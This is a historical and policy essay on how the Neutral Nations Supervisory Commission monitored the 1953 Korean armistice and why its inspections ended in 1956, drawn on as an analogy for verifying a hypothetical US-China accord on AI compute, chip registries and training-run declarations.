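# Neutral supervision of an interim AI arms-control accord: what the Korean armistice shows

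## What did the Korean armistice promise, and what would an interim AI accord promise?

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The fighting stopped on 27 July 1953 under an armistice, a military agreement that did not settle the political dispute. The United Nations Command (UNC), the US-led command that had defended South Korea, signed for the southern side, and the Korean People's Army and the Chinese People's Volunteers signed for the northern side. Both sides meant the armistice as a stopgap, but no peace treaty followed, so it has lasted more than seventy years. Commentators sometimes credit its survival to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), a body of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers who inspected the troops and weapons entering Korea.

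Researchers who fear the most capable AI systems have drafted agreements under which the United States and China would restrict and monitor AI development until it is safe to go further. Such an agreement would be an interim accord like the Korean armistice, meant to hold until the parties reached a fuller settlement. Whether Korea is an encouraging precedent depends on what the commanders promised each other in 1953.

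### The terms of the armistice

Negotiators needed 158 meetings over two years and 17 days to finish the text, according to DocsTeach's *Korean Armistice Agreement*, a teaching page from the US National Archives. The signatories were military commanders, not nations: Mark Clark for the UNC, Kim Il Sung for the Korean People's Army and Peng Dehuai for the Chinese People's Volunteers. The UNC also signed for South Korea's army, and South Korea's government gave only an assurance that it would not obstruct the terms. According to the US government's report on the armistice, forwarded to the United Nations with Wadsworth's (1953) *Letter dated 7 August 1953 from the Acting United States Representative*, the UNC told the northern side that it would not use force against South Korean troops to make them comply.

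The armistice, as printed in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), has 63 paragraphs. Paragraph 12 required the commanders to stop all hostilities in Korea within twelve hours of signing. Each side then had 72 hours to pull its forces two kilometres back from a Military Demarcation Line, which left a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide between the armies. Neither side could commit a hostile act within, from or against the zone. The ceasefire also covered naval and air forces and prohibited a blockade.

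Paragraph 13(c) barred both sides from bringing reinforcements into Korea, but soldiers who had finished a tour could be replaced man for man. Each side could bring in at most 35,000 replacements a month. The total number who had entered since the armistice could never exceed the total who had left, so a side could let its foreign contingent shrink and later restore it, but not raise it above its July 1953 level. Each side had to report arrivals and departures every day, by place and number.

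Under paragraph 13(d), each side could replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that had been lost, worn out or used up, but only piece for piece and with items of the same type and effectiveness. Replacing a worn-out propeller fighter with a jet would have been a breach. Each side had to report every incoming shipment and account for the items being replaced.

These rules governed what crossed into Korea. Neither side had to list the troops and weapons it already had there, and the rules didn't limit how many soldiers either Korean army recruited at home. The UNC had also wanted to ban new military airfields, as Wadsworth's report records, but the northern side refused and the UNC dropped the demand when it signed.

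### The inspectors and the commission above them

The armistice allowed replacement troops and weapons to enter Korea only through ten "ports of entry", several of which were inland towns on rail or air routes. Five were in the south (Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan) and five in the north (Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju). The NNSC stationed one inspection team at each port and kept ten mobile teams in reserve near its headquarters. Each team had at least four officers, half from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia.

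The mobile teams existed mainly to carry out investigations under paragraph 28, which let the senior officer of either side ask the NNSC to investigate a reported breach at its location outside the demilitarised zone, without the other side's consent. This was the only way inspectors could look beyond the ports. They still depended on their hosts, because the local commander supplied drivers, interpreters and communications unless the NNSC brought its own.

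Under paragraph 42(c), the inspectors also had no right to examine the secret design or characteristics of any weapon. This made piece-for-piece replacement harder to verify, because they had to satisfy themselves that a new aircraft was no more effective than the old one without examining the features that might have shown whether it was.

Neutral inspection was the UNC's second choice. According to Wadsworth's report, the UNC had asked for the broadest possible access to all of Korea, and at one point proposed that joint teams from the two sides work throughout the country. That would have come close to party-on-party inspection, in which each side checks the other directly. The northern side rejected the proposal, and the negotiators settled on observers from countries outside the war. The northern side then nominated the Soviet Union as a neutral, which the UNC would not accept. In April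 1952 the UNC offered to accept Poland and Czechoslovakia if the northern side would accept Sweden and Switzerland, and these four countries made up the NNSC. The final text defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the fighting, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

The NNSC reported to the Military Armistice Commission (MAC), the joint body of the two former enemies, which supervised the armistice and was to settle any breach by negotiation. The MAC had ten senior officers, five from each side, and no chairman. The officers who judged an accusation therefore included colleagues of the accused, and nobody could break a deadlock. The four NNSC members had no tie-breaking rule either. When an inspection team could not agree on a report, its members could write their own, but the MAC was to treat these as "informational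 only". The inspectors could observe, investigate and report, but enforcement was left to the commanders who had signed the armistice.

### An interim text with no end date

The commanders bound themselves in the armistice's preamble "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved". To bring that settlement about, they recommended in Paragraph 60 that governments hold a political conference within three months to discuss the withdrawal of foreign forces and the peaceful settlement of the Korean question. According to The Asan Forum's *The 1954 Geneva Conference on Korea*, the United States would have preferred a purely military text but gave way to Chinese and North Korean insistence on the conference.

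Paragraphs 61 and 62 mattered more in the long run. They required both sides to agree to any amendment and kept the terms in force until both sides changed them or a political settlement expressly replaced them. The armistice had no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so it did not depend on the conference succeeding.

The conference opened in Geneva on 26 April 1954, six months late, and the Korean talks collapsed on 15 June. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs blames American obstruction. Fifteen of the countries that had fought under the UNC blamed the communist delegations, which had rejected both the United Nations' authority and supervised elections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the debate, the fifteen also told the UN General Assembly that Geneva counted as the paragraph 60 conference and that its failure left the armistice in effect. The Assembly approved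 their report by 50 votes to 5, with NNSC members Poland and Czechoslovakia voting against.

### Two promises

In 1953 the commanders promised not to fight and not to build up arms in Korea. Paragraph 13 of the armistice presents the limits on arms as a means of keeping the ceasefire stable, but the two promises still differ in ways that matter for any comparison with an AI accord.

An army knows at once when it is attacked and can answer with the forces it already has at the front, but a trainload of aircraft parts that bypasses a port of entry may go unnoticed for months. The supervisors also differed, with joint teams from the two armies watching the demilitarised zone for the MAC and neutral NNSC officers watching the ports. Even at the time of signing, the US government relied more on deterrence than on the inspectors. In the report that Wadsworth forwarded, it called the agreed safeguards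 important but said that the greatest assurance was the enemy's knowledge that an attack would meet a prompt response.

Some of the promises also lasted longer than others. Port inspections ended in June 1956 and the UNC renounced the limit on new weapons a year later, but the armistice stayed in force. Anyone who cites Korea as a success for monitored arms control therefore needs to say which promise succeeded.

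### Compute, chips and thresholds

The equivalent of troops and weapons in an AI accord is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers make a modern AI system by training it, which means using a computer to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the system performs well. Each such process is called a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly, to include later modifications of a finished model as well as the first large run. Using the model afterwards, for example to answer questions, also takes compute but is not training.

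Both activities rely on AI chips, specialised processors that developers install by the thousand. Scher and colleagues use one Nvidia model, the H100, as their unit of measurement. It performs 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format.

A compute threshold is an agreed quantity of compute above which a training run or a facility faces restrictions or must be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish two ways of stating it. Negotiators can count the total operations in a run, abbreviated FLOP, or the speed at which a group of chips works, in FLOP per second. A simple formula connects the two:

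total operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

If each chip sustains the H100's 989 trillion operations a second, sixteen chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Ten thousand chips reach 10²⁴ in about 28 hours. A limit on the size of training runs therefore has little effect unless someone also tracks where large groups of chips are.

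Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their draft agreement on this relationship. They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of such groups and must then update it at least every 90 days. The Korean negotiators never required such an inventory. The draft also provides for tracking new chips from the factory onwards.

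### The reference case

The draft is the most detailed published model for a US-China accord, but it asks for a great deal, including a ban on some kinds of research, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. A more modest accord makes a better match for the armistice. In this reference case the United States and China agree, pending a fuller treaty, to do the following:

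- declare every training run above an agreed compute threshold;
- keep their AI chips in declared facilities;
- admit monitors to check the declarations and the facilities.

The reference case bans no training run. It leaves any cap on the largest runs, or a halt, to the fuller treaty. Its measures are fairly conventional. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations.

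No such accord exists as of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how that will work.

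Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. In the armistice, these correspond to the limits in paragraph 13, the two commissions, and the teams at the ports. The reference case settles only the rules. It leaves open who the monitors are and who judges what they find, and a neutral body like the NNSC is one of several candidates.

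The rules cover more than the Korean ones did in two respects. First, the armistice applied only to the Korean peninsula, so either side could store whatever it liked elsewhere, whereas the reference case covers all of both countries. Second, the Korean commanders were limiting troops under their own command, but many AI chips belong to private companies, so each government would be promising to control the conduct of firms as well as its own.

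A deeper difference is that the two sides in 1953 promised both not to fight and not to build up arms, while the reference case has a counterpart only to the second promise. The United States and China are not at war, so they would have no ceasefire to fall back on if the monitoring lapsed. The Korean ceasefire was largely self-policing because soldiers don't need an inspector to tell them that they are under fire. A secret training run could be considered a hostile act in itself, and Scher and colleagues come close to this view, since their draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. But a government might learn of a rival's undeclared run only after it had finished, if at all.

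## What did the neutral inspectors in Korea see, and why did their inspections end in 1956?

The NNSC inspected Korea's ports of entry for less than three years. Its officers saw plenty of declared traffic in the South and very little in the North. When they searched a northern airfield for smuggled jet fighters, they could not agree on what they had found. The UNC ended the inspections in June 1956. It blamed northern breaches, although by then the inspectors faced heavy restrictions in the South as well.

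### The teams take up their posts

The commission first met on 1 August 1953 and sent its port teams out on 12 August. Friedrich Rihner, the first head of the Swiss delegation, thought the preparations had taken far too long, according to his report in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss government documents (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023). The four delegations spent hours discussing whether inspectors should carry pistols (they decided against it) and what rules to set for cameras and radios. Rihner suspected that the Poles and Czechoslovaks were stalling because some of their equipment had not arrived.

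Helicopters took the southern teams to their posts. The northern teams travelled by train over bombed lines at about 15 kilometres an hour, and some took eight days to arrive. Those bound for Sinanju got out on a plain of bomb craters with no station or hut.

Sweden at first sent 75 people and Switzerland 96, while Poland and Czechoslovakia sent 300 each because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). Their larger delegations did not give them more votes.

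### Checks in the North

Northern officials required two hours' notice of any check, so the inspectors could not make surprise visits. The teams worked from lists of shipments that the northern authorities had announced, and could not examine the original documents. Jonsson takes these details from a history by Urs Mueller-Lhotska, a Swiss colonel. Only the railway station at Manpo and the port at Sinuiju had much traffic. At Manpo the team checked about four trains a week, and its counts always matched the declared figures exactly.

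That perfect record is weak evidence of compliance. A government that chooses which trains to announce, and has two hours to prepare them, can make every declaration accurate and still bring weapons in by another route. Inspectors at Manpo could confirm that the declared trains carried what the North said, but they could not rule out undeclared trains. Inspectors of an AI accord would have the same problem if they could only compare its register of chips with the facilities listed in it.

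Sven Grafström, the first head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju on 12 November 1953. His party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers, found many boxes of apples at the railway station and scrap metal at a second station. Grafström asked twice to cross the bridge over the Yalu, the river that forms the border with China, if only as a tourist. His hosts refused both times, saying it was a border. A Swedish delegate later told the commission that its teams in the North had "seen and heard nothing".

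The North had a long land border, and Grafström thought that effective control would need at least a hundred or so inspection sites on each side instead of five. He also wrote that the NNSC could not stop either side from importing weapons. With four officers to a team, a hundred sites on each side would have needed at least 800 officers, or 200 from each neutral country. The Swiss army was already struggling to find enough suitable volunteers for a delegation of 96.

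It is harder to establish whether the North used other routes. James Lee, a former adviser to the UNC on the MAC, wrote of "strong evidence" that the North had brought in aircraft and other weapons outside the designated ports. The UNC's allies made the same accusation. The inspectors' findings did not confirm it, but the inspectors could not leave the ports, so they would not have seen such shipments.

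The sources also disagree about how long inspections in the North continued. Zala and colleagues write that North Korea allowed no more inspections at its ports after February 1954. But Real's *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea* (2023) describes teams in the North checking announced shipments in 1956. Fritz Real led the Swiss delegation that year and wrote this account as his final report in January 1957, so his version is more reliable. Independent inquiry at the ports had probably ended by 1954, while routine checks of announced shipments continued.

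### Checks in the South

The southern teams had far more to inspect because the UNC was rotating large numbers of foreign troops and replacing their equipment. Rihner noted that some of these teams worked on Sundays as well as weekdays.

Accounts differ on how faithfully the UNC reported all this. According to a Swedish defence textbook that Jonsson cites, the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly", and Mueller-Lhotska also thought that its early reports complied with the armistice. Grafström wrote in November 1953 that the UNC was notoriously careless with its reports on weapons entering and leaving, and that its liaison officers worked badly with the inspection teams, which made the statistics hard for the Swedes and Swiss to evaluate. These accounts are compatible if the UNC was careless rather than dishonest, but an inspector who has only the reports cannot easily tell a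 clerical error from a concealed shipment.

According to a letter of 7 May 1954 catalogued by Dodis (1954), the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, the two sides also reported weapons by different procedures. The Swedish and Swiss members wanted inspectors to be as free as possible to check every movement of material in the ports. From April 1954, however, the southern side imposed limits similar to those in the North. It stopped showing inspectors original documents and required the teams to apply before checking a rotation of troops. Mueller-Lhotska concluded that the commission had now lost its "active and independent role" on both sides of the line.

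Conditions for the inspectors in the South had worsened by 1956. Real described massive restrictions as the main difficulty in their work. The UNC justified the restrictions as security measures, meant above all to prevent incidents between the inspectors and South Koreans, whose government was hostile to the commission. The UNC had also handed much of the running of the ports to South Korean military and civilian services. The effect, in Real's words, was to freeze inspection work, which he found hard to reconcile with either the wording or the purpose of the armistice.

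The UNC also offered helicopter flights over the ports as a substitute for inspections on the ground. Real accepted aerial inspection in principle, but insisted that it remain an exception and be effective in each case. An officer in a helicopter can see that a ship is unloading, but not whether the crates contain what the paperwork lists.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members rarely complained about any of this. Real thought they wanted above all to preserve the commission. They did insist on physically inspecting every announced shipment in the North, whereas teams in the South often checked smaller movements only on paper. Real suspected them of collecting material to show that northern inspections were more effective, so he told the Swiss officers in the North to use paper checks too. The Poles and Czechoslovaks resisted but then gave in, and the number of physical checks fell.

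### The prison camps and Uiju airfield

Inspectors at the ports could see little of what happened elsewhere, so mobile teams were supposed to investigate reported breaches in other places under paragraph 28. The NNSC required a team to be ready to leave within two hours.

The northern side made the first request in August 1953, accusing the UNC of obstructing North Korean and Chinese Red Cross representatives in three prisoner-of-war camps in the South. Three teams left on 21 August and questioned witnesses through several layers of interpreters. Two of the teams could not agree on a report, so the Polish and Czechoslovak members wrote one version and the Swedish and Swiss members another. The full commission argued for days, split the same way, and sent the MAC a report in two parts. The MAC noted and filed it, and Rihner gave the final result as "nothing".

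On 12 October the UNC in turn asked for a team to go to Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that the North had secretly brought in jet fighters packed in transport containers after the armistice. Mueller-Lhotska identifies them as Soviet-built MiGs. If the intelligence was right, the North had broken the ban in paragraph 13(d) on bringing in reinforcing aircraft.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members first asked how such a shipment could have been possible and refused to send a team. They argued that a side could decline a visit, although paragraph 28 did not require its consent. They then objected that the request referred to "Communists" instead of the Korean People's Army and the Chinese People's Volunteers. Rihner admitted that the UNC had drafted the request carelessly. The UNC supplied a corrected text on 13 October. More technical arguments followed, and the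 team left two days late.

The team, chaired by a Swiss officer, inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers. There were evidently fighters on the base, because the Swiss member said the team needed to establish whether the planes had been there since the war or had arrived after the armistice. He asked the base commander for the aviation log, which might have settled the question, but the commander refused at once.

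The dispute then moved to the commission's headquarters at Panmunjom, where the Czechoslovak members proposed reporting that the fighters had been at Uiju during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree. Jonsson says that the commission therefore made no report to the MAC, even though its members had agreed on some conclusions. Rihner also says that a common report proved impossible, but he attached to his account a joint report with two different evaluations. Most likely, the members agreed on what the team had seen but disagreed on what it meant. Either way, the MAC never received an agreed finding on whether the North had smuggled aircraft.

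The even split let two members delay the search and then block a finding, but the inspectors faced other obstacles too. According to Jonsson, the UNC received its intelligence immediately after the signing, eleven weeks before it asked for a team. If so, the North had far more time to unpack and move the aircraft before the request than it gained from the two-day delay afterwards. A casting vote would have got the team to Uiju sooner, but the inspectors would still have had no access to the log. A better voting rule would likewise solve only part of the problem for an AI inspectorate.

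Rihner doubted that his Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues were free to decide for themselves. They had to put off votes on any important question until the next day, and other officers told him that the two delegations' radio stations were transmitting almost day and night. The Swiss lost some of their own independence as a result. According to Zala and colleagues, they had to keep siding with Sweden to balance the fixed line of the two communist delegations, though Rihner did support the communist side in a few votes.

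By the end of 1953 the NNSC had used only four of its ten mobile teams, three for the prison camps and one for Uiju. It later adopted a Swiss proposal to cut the number of mobile teams to six. In February 1954 the Swedish member asked his colleagues whether they would send a team to the North only if North Korea admitted a breach. If so, he said, they might as well cancel paragraph 28 of the armistice.

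### Sweden and Switzerland look for a way out

By April 1954 Paul Mohn, who had succeeded Grafström, was calling for the commission's abolition. In December Sweden's ambassador told the UN General Assembly's political committee that his government might reconsider its participation unless the Korean question was resolved soon. He complained that a small country was supplying many qualified people for a task they could not perform. The Swiss had similar complaints, and their mission had cost nearly five million francs by the end of 1954.

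Sweden and Switzerland nevertheless stayed. The United States and South Korea also wanted to dissolve the commission, and the Swiss government, which had accepted the task on the understanding that it served both sides equally, feared that leaving would make Switzerland look like an instrument of American policy. Both governments also worried about their relations with China and the Soviet Union. Leaving became harder for them as Washington pressed them more openly to do it.

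The American plans went further than ending inspections. On 31 January 1955 the UNC's commander recommended dissolving the NNSC and cancelling the limits on reinforcement in paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d), unilaterally if necessary. Washington's reply, published as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955), shows that the Department of Defense supported the commander. The State Department, however, called the step "politically and legally undesirable" because the United States had concluded the armistice on behalf of the United Nations after consulting fifteen other governments.

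The State Department preferred to persuade the Swiss and Swedes either to withdraw or to cut the inspectorate to no more than two teams based in the demilitarised zone. Either step would give the UNC grounds to remove the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors from the South. Washington also asked the commander for a "fully documented case" on northern violations that it could publish. Jonsson reports that American officials readily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile countries, but found it harder to prove the violations.

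The South Korean government also applied pressure. Around the turn of 1955, its chief of police advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country "peacefully" because he could not guarantee their safety. The UNC and South Korea accused the two delegations of spying. Lee repeated the charge and wrote that they regularly vetoed investigations in the North while gathering intelligence in the South. Officers from two Soviet allies posted at an enemy's main supply ports would certainly have had the opportunity to spy. But in the passages Jonsson quotes, neither Lee nor the UNC points to a particular case.

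As a compromise, the NNSC proposed in a letter of 3 May 1955, summarised in Dodis (1955), to reduce the ports with teams from five to three on each side and to staff each team from two countries instead of four. By September 1955 only six port teams remained, at Sinuiju, Manpo and Sinanju in the North and at Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan in the South. Sweden had wanted to withdraw all the port teams and leave the commission to analyse the reports that the two sides sent in. Switzerland supported the idea, but Poland and Czechoslovakia insisted that any reduction stay within the terms of the armistice.

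In a note of 9 April 1956, China argued that the commission's difficulties would disappear only when Korea was peacefully unified and foreign forces had left, and it proposed a new conference on both subjects. Meanwhile, the American position was hardening. Press' *Korean Truce Supervision* (1956), a New Zealand newspaper article, reported on 7 May that Washington had told its allies that steps should be taken soon to abolish the commission. The allies turned down the Chinese proposal on 28 May.

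### The announcement of 31 May 1956

Three days later General Robert Gard, the UNC's senior member on the MAC, announced that the UNC was suspending the armistice provisions that governed the NNSC's work in South Korea. He told the NNSC to withdraw its teams from Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan.

Gard argued that the North had evaded the limits on weapons and refused to cooperate with inspectors, and that the Polish and Czechoslovak members had helped it do so. As evidence, he cited the North's 162 weapons reports, none of which mentioned aircraft, against the 1,969 that the UNC submitted in the same period. The length of that period is unclear because Jonsson starts the count in June 1955 but gives this as the date when the armistice took effect, which was in 1953. The count may therefore have begun in either year.

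The UNC had filed about twelve times as many reports, but that does not show how many weapons either side imported. Each shipment needed its own report, so an army supplied from overseas would file many even if both sides were honest. The absence of aircraft from the northern reports is more suspicious. The United States had told its allies early in 1955 that the North had illegally built up a force of jet fighters, and if that was true, the northern reports were incomplete. The North maintained that it had brought in no weapons from abroad. The inspectors could not determine which account was true.

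Gard also said that the UNC had "faithfully observed" the armistice and had fully cooperated with inspections in its territory. The claim of full cooperation is hard to accept, because inspections in the South had been limited since April 1954. Gard did not mention these limits, and Real was preparing to raise them with the UNC when the suspension made the subject irrelevant.

The legal argument was that a party may stop performing part of a contract when the other party breaks it. According to the U.S. State Department's summary of the allied command's August report to the United Nations, the command called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had failed to comply. The suspension was provisional and would last as long as the North "continued in default". The command said it had been left with no alternative.

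Jonsson considers the suspension a breach of paragraphs 61 and 62, which required both sides to agree to any amendment. The Polish and Czechoslovak members also treated it as illegal from the start. The UNC could reply that it had only suspended its performance until the North resumed its own, and had not amended the armistice. But the armistice did not say who should decide whether the North was in default, and the evenly divided MAC would not have agreed, so in practice the UNC judged its own claim. Real declined to rule on the claim, writing that the question lay outside the NNSC's powers and that the commission probably lacked the evidence to settle it anyway.

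### The northern reply and the withdrawal

The northern side protested sharply, but it wanted the commission to survive and agreed to bring the port teams back to Panmunjom temporarily. At a MAC meeting on 4 June, it accused the UNC of violations of its own, demanded that Gard withdraw his statement, and backed an earlier Swedish proposal to withdraw the teams for a time. The UNC responded by demanding that the North correct its reports back to 1953, stop importing weapons illegally and remove those it had imported over the past three years.

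By this point both sides accepted that the teams would leave the ports. They disagreed over whether this would happen by mutual consent or on the UNC's orders, and Real thought the difference mattered. The other three delegations were at first ready to comply with the orders. He persuaded them to send the MAC a letter on 5 June in which all four offered to withdraw the teams provisionally, without changing the commission's legal status. The two sides were too far apart to accept even this offer.

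On the evening of 8 June Gard wrote to the commission that the suspension would take effect the next day. The commission's secretariat had about four hours to act. The members met after midnight, voted unanimously to recall every team and sent out the order over the only telephone line in the Swiss camp. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers at Pusan left the same day. The northern teams left on 10 and 11 June and reached Panmunjom on 12 June.

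Real formally objected that the UNC had fallen short of minimum international courtesy. The Poles and Czechoslovaks also complained, but the Swedish member, on his government's instructions, made no criticism. The Swiss delegation fell from 96 people to 14 on 9 June.

### What the UNC suspended

Accounts differ on which paragraphs were suspended. Jonsson lists paragraphs 13(c), 28, 42(c) and 43, and says that the UNC would continue to observe paragraph 13(d). Taken literally, this would mean that the UNC dropped the limit on foreign troops in paragraph 13(c) a year before it dropped the limit on weapons in paragraph 13(d).

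The documents from 1956 and 1957 suggest that the suspension was narrower. The British government told Parliament on 4 June 1956 that the allies had suspended only the provisions on the NNSC's operations in South Korea and regarded all the others as still in force (Hansard, 1956). Real confirms that the UNC did not question paragraph 13(d), and that both sides kept sending the commission daily reports of troop and weapons movements. Paragraph 13(c) both limits troops and instructs the NNSC to inspect their rotation, and the UNC most likely suspended only the instruction. The position after 9 June 1956 was therefore as follows.

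| Subject | Paragraph | After 9 June 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on foreign troops | 13(c) | In force, with daily reports |
| Limit on new weapons | 13(d) | In force until June 1957, with daily reports |
| Inspection at the ports | 13(c), 13(d), 42(c), 43 | Suspended in the South; teams in the North withdrawn |
| Investigations outside the demilitarised zone | 28 | Suspended in the South; the North said that the NNSC kept some powers |

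Both sides still promised not to reinforce and still declared what they brought in, but nobody checked the declarations. The NNSC could previously compare them with its own teams' incomplete figures, but now it could only process the figures each side chose to supply.

### Northern obstruction and American aims

The evidence supports the UNC's complaint that the North had obstructed inspections. The northern restrictions began as soon as the teams arrived in August 1953, several months before the southern ones. Swedish and Swiss officers who had no wish to help Washington described the northern restrictions in detail. The obstruction also put the UNC at a disadvantage. The American scholar Fred Iklé later called the commission "worse than useless", because it could do nothing about a northern build-up but inhibited the American response. The British government spoke of an "inequitable burden"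 on the UNC.

It is less clear that this obstruction explains the timing. Real noted that most of the charges against the Polish and Czechoslovak members dated from between 1953 and the summer of 1955, so they were hardly a reason to act suddenly in mid-1956. He thought several pressures had built up together. American commanders were worried about northern weapons, the South Korean government was threatening new demonstrations against the inspectors, and Swiss and Swedish diplomacy was moving too slowly for Washington. The Chinese note of April had then forced the allies to take a position.

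American commanders also wanted new weapons for their own forces. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, argues that the UNC suspended inspections to prepare for bringing in modern arms, including nuclear-capable missiles. The commander had recommended ending the inspections and the limits together in January 1955, which supports this reading. But the suspension did not permit any new weapons, and the State Department had resisted his proposal. Northern obstruction gave the UNC a justification its allies could accept, and the wish to rearm probably explains why its commanders were so eager to use it.

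Real believed that the inspection system had been bound to fail and that Switzerland was not to blame. He still regretted that the Swiss had not formally recommended stronger inspection rules in the commission's early days, as paragraph 49 of the armistice allowed. He wrote that the recommendation would probably have been refused, but Switzerland could then have shown that it had tried to make the system work.

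## Why did the armistice hold after inspections and the weapons limit were gone?

For a year after the inspectors left the ports, paragraph 13(d) still allowed each side to replace its weapons only piece for piece. The UNC abandoned this limit on 21 June 1957, when General Homer Litzenberg, its senior member on the MAC, announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the paragraph. According to the U.S. State Department, he said the suspension would last until the two sides were in balance again and the northern side had shown it was willing to comply. General Jung Kook Rok replied for the northern side that the UNC wanted to "wreck the Armistice Agreement" and make South Korea a base for atomic warfare. From then on the UNC reported its troop rotations to the NNSC but not its weapons.

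Full-scale war did not follow, then or later, although both sides were now free to rearm.

### A rule that froze weapons in 1953

Paragraph 13(d) required each replacement to be of the same type, which held both armies at the technical level of July 1953. As arms factories moved on to newer models, they stopped making some types of aircraft and guns, and an army could no longer lawfully replace its losses of those types. An army that obeyed the rule would therefore shrink as well as age. South Korea was still flying the F-51, a propeller fighter of the Second World War, in November 1956, when the northern side shot one down. If both sides had obeyed, their weapons would have aged together and the balance might have survived, but the UNC believed that it alone was obeying.

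American officials first tried to stretch the rule. In October 1956, State and Defense Department lawyers decided that most of the new equipment the military wanted could count as replacements under a "liberal interpretation" (Parsons, 1956, *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Parsons)*). The State lawyers wanted an assurance that each item was the closest match in current American use. The State Department later admitted that to a layman some of the new types looked "far removed" from the old ones.

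Three items caused more difficulty: the 280 mm gun, the Honest John rocket and the Nike anti-aircraft missile. All three had "dual capability", meaning they could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the UNC had none of them in Korea in 1953. The gun had fired a 15-kiloton nuclear shell in a Nevada test two months before the armistice, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of U.S. Deployments 1958-1991* (2019). That is about the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The lawyers thought the UNC could bring in such weapons under paragraph 13(d) only with concrete evidence that the North had brought in nuclear-capable weapons.

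In a second memorandum that November, Parsons argued that the UNC had no need to suspend the paragraph. He called it the most important part of the armistice after the ceasefire, and warned that without it the North could legally import any weapons without reporting them. He thought suspension would make sense only if the North were building up sharply, and he did not believe it was. He also noted that, because of inaccuracies in its accounts soon after the armistice, the UNC had not kept proper track of its destroyed and worn-out equipment, so it could not claim all the replacements it was due.

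Ageing equipment therefore explains why the rule needed to change, but not why the UNC dropped it altogether. The commanders could have agreed to amend it under paragraph 61. In these memoranda, American officials discussed reinterpreting or suspending the rule, but not asking the northern side to update it.

By April 1957 Washington was preparing its public case. *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs* (Ockey, 1957) outlines a plan that combined two arguments. The first, already used in 1956, was that northern breaches gave the UNC a right to redress. The second was that the UNC could no longer obtain equipment of the 1953 types. The plan also had the UNC state that its conduct had been in "strict conformity" with the paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with what Parsons had written about its accounts.

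The two arguments also called for different remedies. Litzenberg offered to restore the limit once the North complied, but even then the UNC could not have followed it for long, because the old aircraft were no longer in production.

### Evidence that convinced only Washington

American officials still could not prove to anyone else that the North was cheating. According to the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, January 18, 1957* (1957), both the State and Defense Departments found the evidence convincing, but State Department officials pointed out that it was "not in a form which can be used" to persuade the Swiss, the Swedes, the fifteen allies or the United Nations. The Defense Department agreed to assemble a better case as a top priority.

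That spring the State Department proposed sending nuclear-capable weapons to Korea only once there was "publishable evidence" of sufficiently serious northern violations, according to a record at the National Security Archive. In May, Defense officials told the allies that the northern air force had 625 planes, another document in the archive shows. That total did not prove a breach, because the UNC had to show which aircraft had arrived since July 1953, and the port inspectors had not been able to supply that information.

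The northern side denied the accusations against it. Puzanov (1957), in *The Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK A. M. PUZANOV*, records that on 11 June the North Korean foreign minister, Nam Il, told friendly ambassadors that the Americans were using "provocative fabrications" to legalise new weapons for the South. Nam Il had an obvious interest in saying so. Jonsson (2009), in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula*, a book-length study of both commissions, notes reports that the North rearmed first but thinks it virtually impossible to judge which side broke the limit more. Neither side has ever admitted a breach. Jonsson also considers the rule unworkable, because it ignored technical progress and did not cover weapons made inside Korea.

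Money also mattered. The January meeting opened with a reminder that the United States was spending about $1.25 billion a year in Korea. The Defense Department hoped modern weapons would eventually allow a smaller, cheaper South Korean army. Lee Jae-Bong, in *U.S. Deployment of Nuclear Weapons in 1950s South Korea*, goes further, arguing that the UNC removed the inspectors in 1956 and dropped the weapons limit in 1957 to bring in nuclear weapons and save money.

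The American papers support him more clearly on 1957 than on 1956. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the UNC's commander, warned in his *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Lemnitzer)* that if the UNC removed the inspectors before it dropped the weapons limit, the communists would accuse it of clearing the way for new weapons. The State and Defense Departments still preferred to handle the two questions separately, and in November 1956 the State Department was still opposed to suspending the limit.

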